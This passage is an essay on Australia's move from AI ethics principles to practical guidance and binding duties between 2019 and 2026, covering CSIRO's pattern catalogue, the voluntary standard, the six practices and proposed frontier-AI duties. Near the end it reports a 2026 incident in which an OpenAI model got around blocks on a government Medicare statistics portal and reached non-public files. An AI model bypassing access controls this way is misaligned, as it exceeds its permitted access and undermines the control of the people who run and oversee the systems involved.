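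Lu and colleagues ended the catalogue paper with a plan to test the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects. CSIRO's *Operationalising Responsible AI* sets out a programme in which researchers assess a project's risks, help reduce them and then evaluate whether the tools worked. CSIRO also acknowledges in the online catalogue that using patterns may itself create risks and costs. An evaluation of the clinical tool would need to compare how many seriously ill patients the hospital missed with and without the override and alerts, not just count how often clinicians used the button.

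Measurement is another difficulty. The researchers acknowledge in the roadmap that some principles are hard to define and quantify, and that work on turning human values into requirements covers only a small subset of them. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* warns that ratings may be subjective, especially for principles like these. Teams may end up measuring whatever is easy to measure. The hospital can count every override, but it has no obvious way to measure how far the tool respects a patient's autonomy, and a manager with a dashboard will probably pay more attention to the override count.

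The patterns also assume a good deal of control over the model. The catalogue distinguishes companies that produce AI technology from those that build products with it, and the second group often knows little about the training data. If the hospital's tool ran on another company's model, the override, log, acceptance test and alert would still work, because they are part of the hospital's own software. But when the alert went off in April, the team would not be able to look up how many people over 80 were in the training data, and it could go back to the old version only if the supplier still offered it.

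The group's later work deals with some of this. Whittle co-wrote several papers on systems that use foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can build on. CSIRO (2025) lists a catalogue of patterns for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, and a "Swiss cheese" design with several layers of safeguards, so that one layer can catch what another misses. A team can put safeguards like these around a model it did not train.

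The same list includes more than 300 questions for assessing risks and more than 100 metrics. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), including Whittle, present the tool containing these questions in *Responsible AI Question Bank*. The questions could help a hospital work out what to ask its supplier, but the supplier does not have to answer. A more forceful option, from the roadmap's governance section, is to write quality terms for data and models into contracts. The hospital could insist on advance notice of any new version and on test results by age group. A large hospital network might get those terms from a supplier, but a small clinic probably would not.

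## Australia's move from principles to practices, 2024 to 2026

Much of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the federal government published on 5 September 2024, also deals with supplier contracts. Its ten "guardrails" cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and ways for people to challenge a result. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its *Introduction to the standard* that it wrote the standard mainly for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. Deployers outnumber developers in Australia and had the greatest need for help. Most of them buy their AI from someone else, so the department added advice on what to ask of a supplier.

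The department left the more complex guidance for developers to the next version. Nearly five years after the eight principles came out, developers, the group Whittle was most concerned about, still did not have that guidance.

The next version came out on 21 October 2025 as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The National AI Centre, which wrote it, cut the ten guardrails to six practices:

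1. Decide who is accountable, both for each AI system and for the organisation's AI policies.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly, which includes giving people a way to complain.
3. Measure and manage risks, and report serious incidents.
4. Share essential information with users, affected people and other companies in the supply chain.
5. Test and monitor, before release and afterwards.
6. Maintain human control, including the ability to shut a system down.

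The guidance has two versions. "Foundations" is for organisations that are new to AI, including small businesses, and includes templates for documents such as an AI policy. "Implementation practices" is for technical experts and governance staff. It covers both developers and deployers, and labels the items most relevant to each.

### The present status of the eight principles

The government has not formally withdrawn the eight principles, but its web pages are inconsistent about whether they are still in use. The principles' own page, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated on 2 December 2025, now uses the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments. According to a note at the top, the new guidance "evolves" both the principles and the ten guardrails. The background material and case studies have moved to the National Library's web archive.

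Elsewhere, the government still presents the principles as current. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the guidance "remains aligned" with them. A training video in the Australian Government's *Essential AI practices*, still online in November 2026, recommends them as a guide to how Australians want AI systems to behave. The department seems to have kept the principles as a statement of values but no longer uses them as working guidance.

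### Reliability and safety compared with "test and monitor"

The change of format matters only if it lets developers do something they could not do before. Reliability is a fairly hard test, because the 2019 principle on reliability was already one of the more practical. The table compares that principle with the "test and monitor" practice in the technical version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025).

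| The principle (2019) | The practice (2025) | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Test systems to ensure they keep meeting their purpose | Set acceptance criteria and test methods that reflect the system's use and risks, then document the results | The pass mark, and how many cases to test |
| Monitor systems and address problems | Track measures linked to each identified risk, and plan a response to foreseeable harms | Which measures, and how large a change should trigger the response |
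| Identify who is responsible for safety | Get the accountable person's written approval before release, with reasons based on the tests | What happens if that person is under pressure to approve |
| Keep safety measures in proportion to risk | Decide whether the system needs regular audits, and have someone independent review the tests of higher-risk systems | How much risk calls for an audit |
| No advice on suppliers' tests | Ask the supplier for its test methods and results, and compare them with your own criteria | What to do if the supplier refuses |

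Another item is for developers of general-purpose models, who should expand their safety evaluations as a model's abilities grow. Examples include testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks and whether users can bypass its safeguards.

The practice improves on the principle. A team building the clinical tool that flags high-risk patients could have claimed to follow the principle after almost any amount of testing. The practice requires written criteria, a record of the tests and a signed approval, and an auditor can check whether these exist.

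The auditor would have more trouble judging whether the tests are any good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital requires the tool to flag at least 90% of patients who later become seriously ill. It runs the tool on the old records of 50 such patients, and the tool flags 45, or 90%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. If the tool had flagged 450 out of 500, the range would be about 87% to 92%. Both tests would satisfy the practice, and so would a test with a pass mark of 60%. A tool that flagged every patient in the hospital would also pass, unless the team had set a limit on false alarms.

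The National AI Centre could have explained how to choose a pass mark, for example with a worked case or advice on sample sizes, although it could hardly have set a single mark for hospitals, banks and grass forecasters.

The Centre gives the developer of the loan system less help. It uses lending decisions as an example of high-risk AI, and defines unfairness as "unjustified differential treatment that preferentially benefits certain groups more than others". It adds that treating men and women differently can be justified in healthcare, but does not explain how to tell whether a gap between two groups of borrowers is justified.

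The division of responsibility between companies is another weakness. CSIRO's interviewees had disagreed about developers' obligations once a client takes over a system. In the Centre's October 2025 document, the item on dividing responsibility along the supply chain opens with two sentences repeated from an earlier item about staff skills. They don't fit the list of tasks that follows, so readers have to guess what the item means. Under the next item, which is clearer, developers should document their obligations to the organisations that build on their models.

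The National AI Centre cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. This supports Whittle's view that agreeing with principles changes little. It also casts slight doubt on his remedy of practical guidance, because the survey came out almost a year after the 2024 standard had given deployers such guidance. Some deployers may never have read it, and others may have lacked the resources to follow it, since the Centre reports that smaller organisations struggle with the more resource-intensive practices.

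### Whether Whittle or Data61 influenced the change

There is no good evidence that Whittle or Data61 caused the government's change of approach. The National AI Centre mentions neither of them in its account of how it developed the 2025 guidance. It says it consulted industry, and that most participants wanted guidance that was more accessible, actionable and streamlined. That demand would be enough to explain the change.

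CSIRO may have contributed to the 2024 standard. RIMPA (2024), a records-management association, wrote that the government had introduced it through the industry department and CSIRO. In *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024), the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, also reported contributing expertise. Neither organisation credits Whittle's argument. The guidance resembles the 2022 roadmap in places, such as acceptance criteria and monitoring after release, but the Centre also drew on international standards. The evidence shows only that Whittle and the government agree on the direction.

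Whittle left CSIRO the month after the guidance came out. In 2026 CSIRO announced that it would merge Data61 with its manufacturing unit.

### Know-how and duty

Both the standard and the guidance are voluntary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources states in *The 10 guardrails* that the 2024 standard creates no new legal duties. A company can still skip the testing to save money, so AI ethics may need duties and enforcement more than know-how.

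The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a well-known version of this argument in 2019, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Many sets of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, which do seem to influence what doctors do. Mittelstadt argued that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- Shared aims. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
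- Professional history and norms. Medicine has a long tradition of codes and debate about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- Proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and professional bodies issue detailed guidance, and both have had decades to learn from cases.
- Legal and professional accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. An AI developer generally has no licence to lose.

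Whittle's guidance, processes and tools mainly supply the methods. They don't give a bank the same aims as its loan applicants, and they carry no penalties. The roadmap's idea of writing responsible AI into the chief executive's contract would go further, but a board would have to be willing to do it.

Whittle could fairly reply that he never thought methods were enough, since the CSIRO interview study he co-wrote also calls for professional codes, regulation and redress. He could add that enforcement depends on know-how. When a patient sues a doctor, a court can compare the treatment with what competent doctors normally do. A court enforcing a general duty to build "reliable" AI would have much less to compare the system with. On this view, Mittelstadt's four conditions support each other, and Whittle was working on one of them.

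That reply answers the claim that methods are pointless, but it doesn't show that a lack of methods currently holds companies back. An incident in 2026 suggests that sometimes it doesn't. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day. The files contained no personal details, but Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the delay and the unauthorised access "completely unacceptable".

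The National AI Centre's guidance had already advised developers to report serious incidents "in a reasonable timeframe". OpenAI did not need a template to report the breach sooner. If it knew about the breach in June or July, the problem was that nothing obliged it to report sooner. If it discovered the breach only in September, better monitoring would have helped, and Whittle's tools are meant to fill that kind of gap.

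### Binding rules in late 2026

Australia has no general AI law, but many existing laws apply to AI. The National AI Centre's guidance lists anti-discrimination, privacy and consumer law, negligence, and company directors' duties. A lender whose software unlawfully discriminates cannot use the voluntary status of the AI guidance as a defence.

In 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI on the same day it released the voluntary standard. The National AI Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) closely matched nine of them, so companies could practise for the planned law. The remaining mandatory guardrail would have required conformity assessments, which are checks that a system meets the rules. The voluntary standard instead had a guardrail on consulting stakeholders.

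Legislation did not follow this move to practices. When the 2025 guidance replaced the standard after only a year, the law firm White & Case wrote in *Australia launches new AI guidance* that the change put the mandatory guardrails in doubt. The government's National AI Plan then favoured "targeted laws where needed", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In August 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie's overview, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, still described a system of voluntary guidance with no comprehensive AI Act.

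The OpenAI incident pushed the government towards binding rules for a small number of companies. On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced six duties for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them. The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
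- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- meet updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator could impose significant penalties, but at the time of the announcement the government had not specified the size of the penalties or a date for the bill. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider mandatory reporting. Two weeks later, a parliamentary committee also backed a regulator and published more than 40 recommendations of its own. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none of these was yet law.

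Several of the six duties would make practices from the 2025 guidance mandatory, including independent evaluation and incident reporting. This is roughly the combination of methods and enforcement that Whittle's co-authored paper and Mittelstadt's argument both point to. But the duties would not apply to a bank that builds its own loan model or a hospital that buys a risk tool.

Other measures may reach those organisations eventually. In July 2026 the government set up the Office of AI in the prime minister's department, which is designing national AI standards. Mark Neely writes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) that the government intends to legislate these standards in early 2027. The first proposals concern large data centres and the training of frontier models. The government has also released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care, which the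 Attorney-General's Department says would make AI companies responsible for building in safety from the start.

One binding rule that does affect the loan developer starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely points out that this duty applies even if a person reviews the program's output. A bank that uses scoring software will have to mention it, which gives the transparency principle some legal force. Applicants will still have to find and read the privacy policy, and the rule does not require the bank to explain how it decided that its scores were fair.
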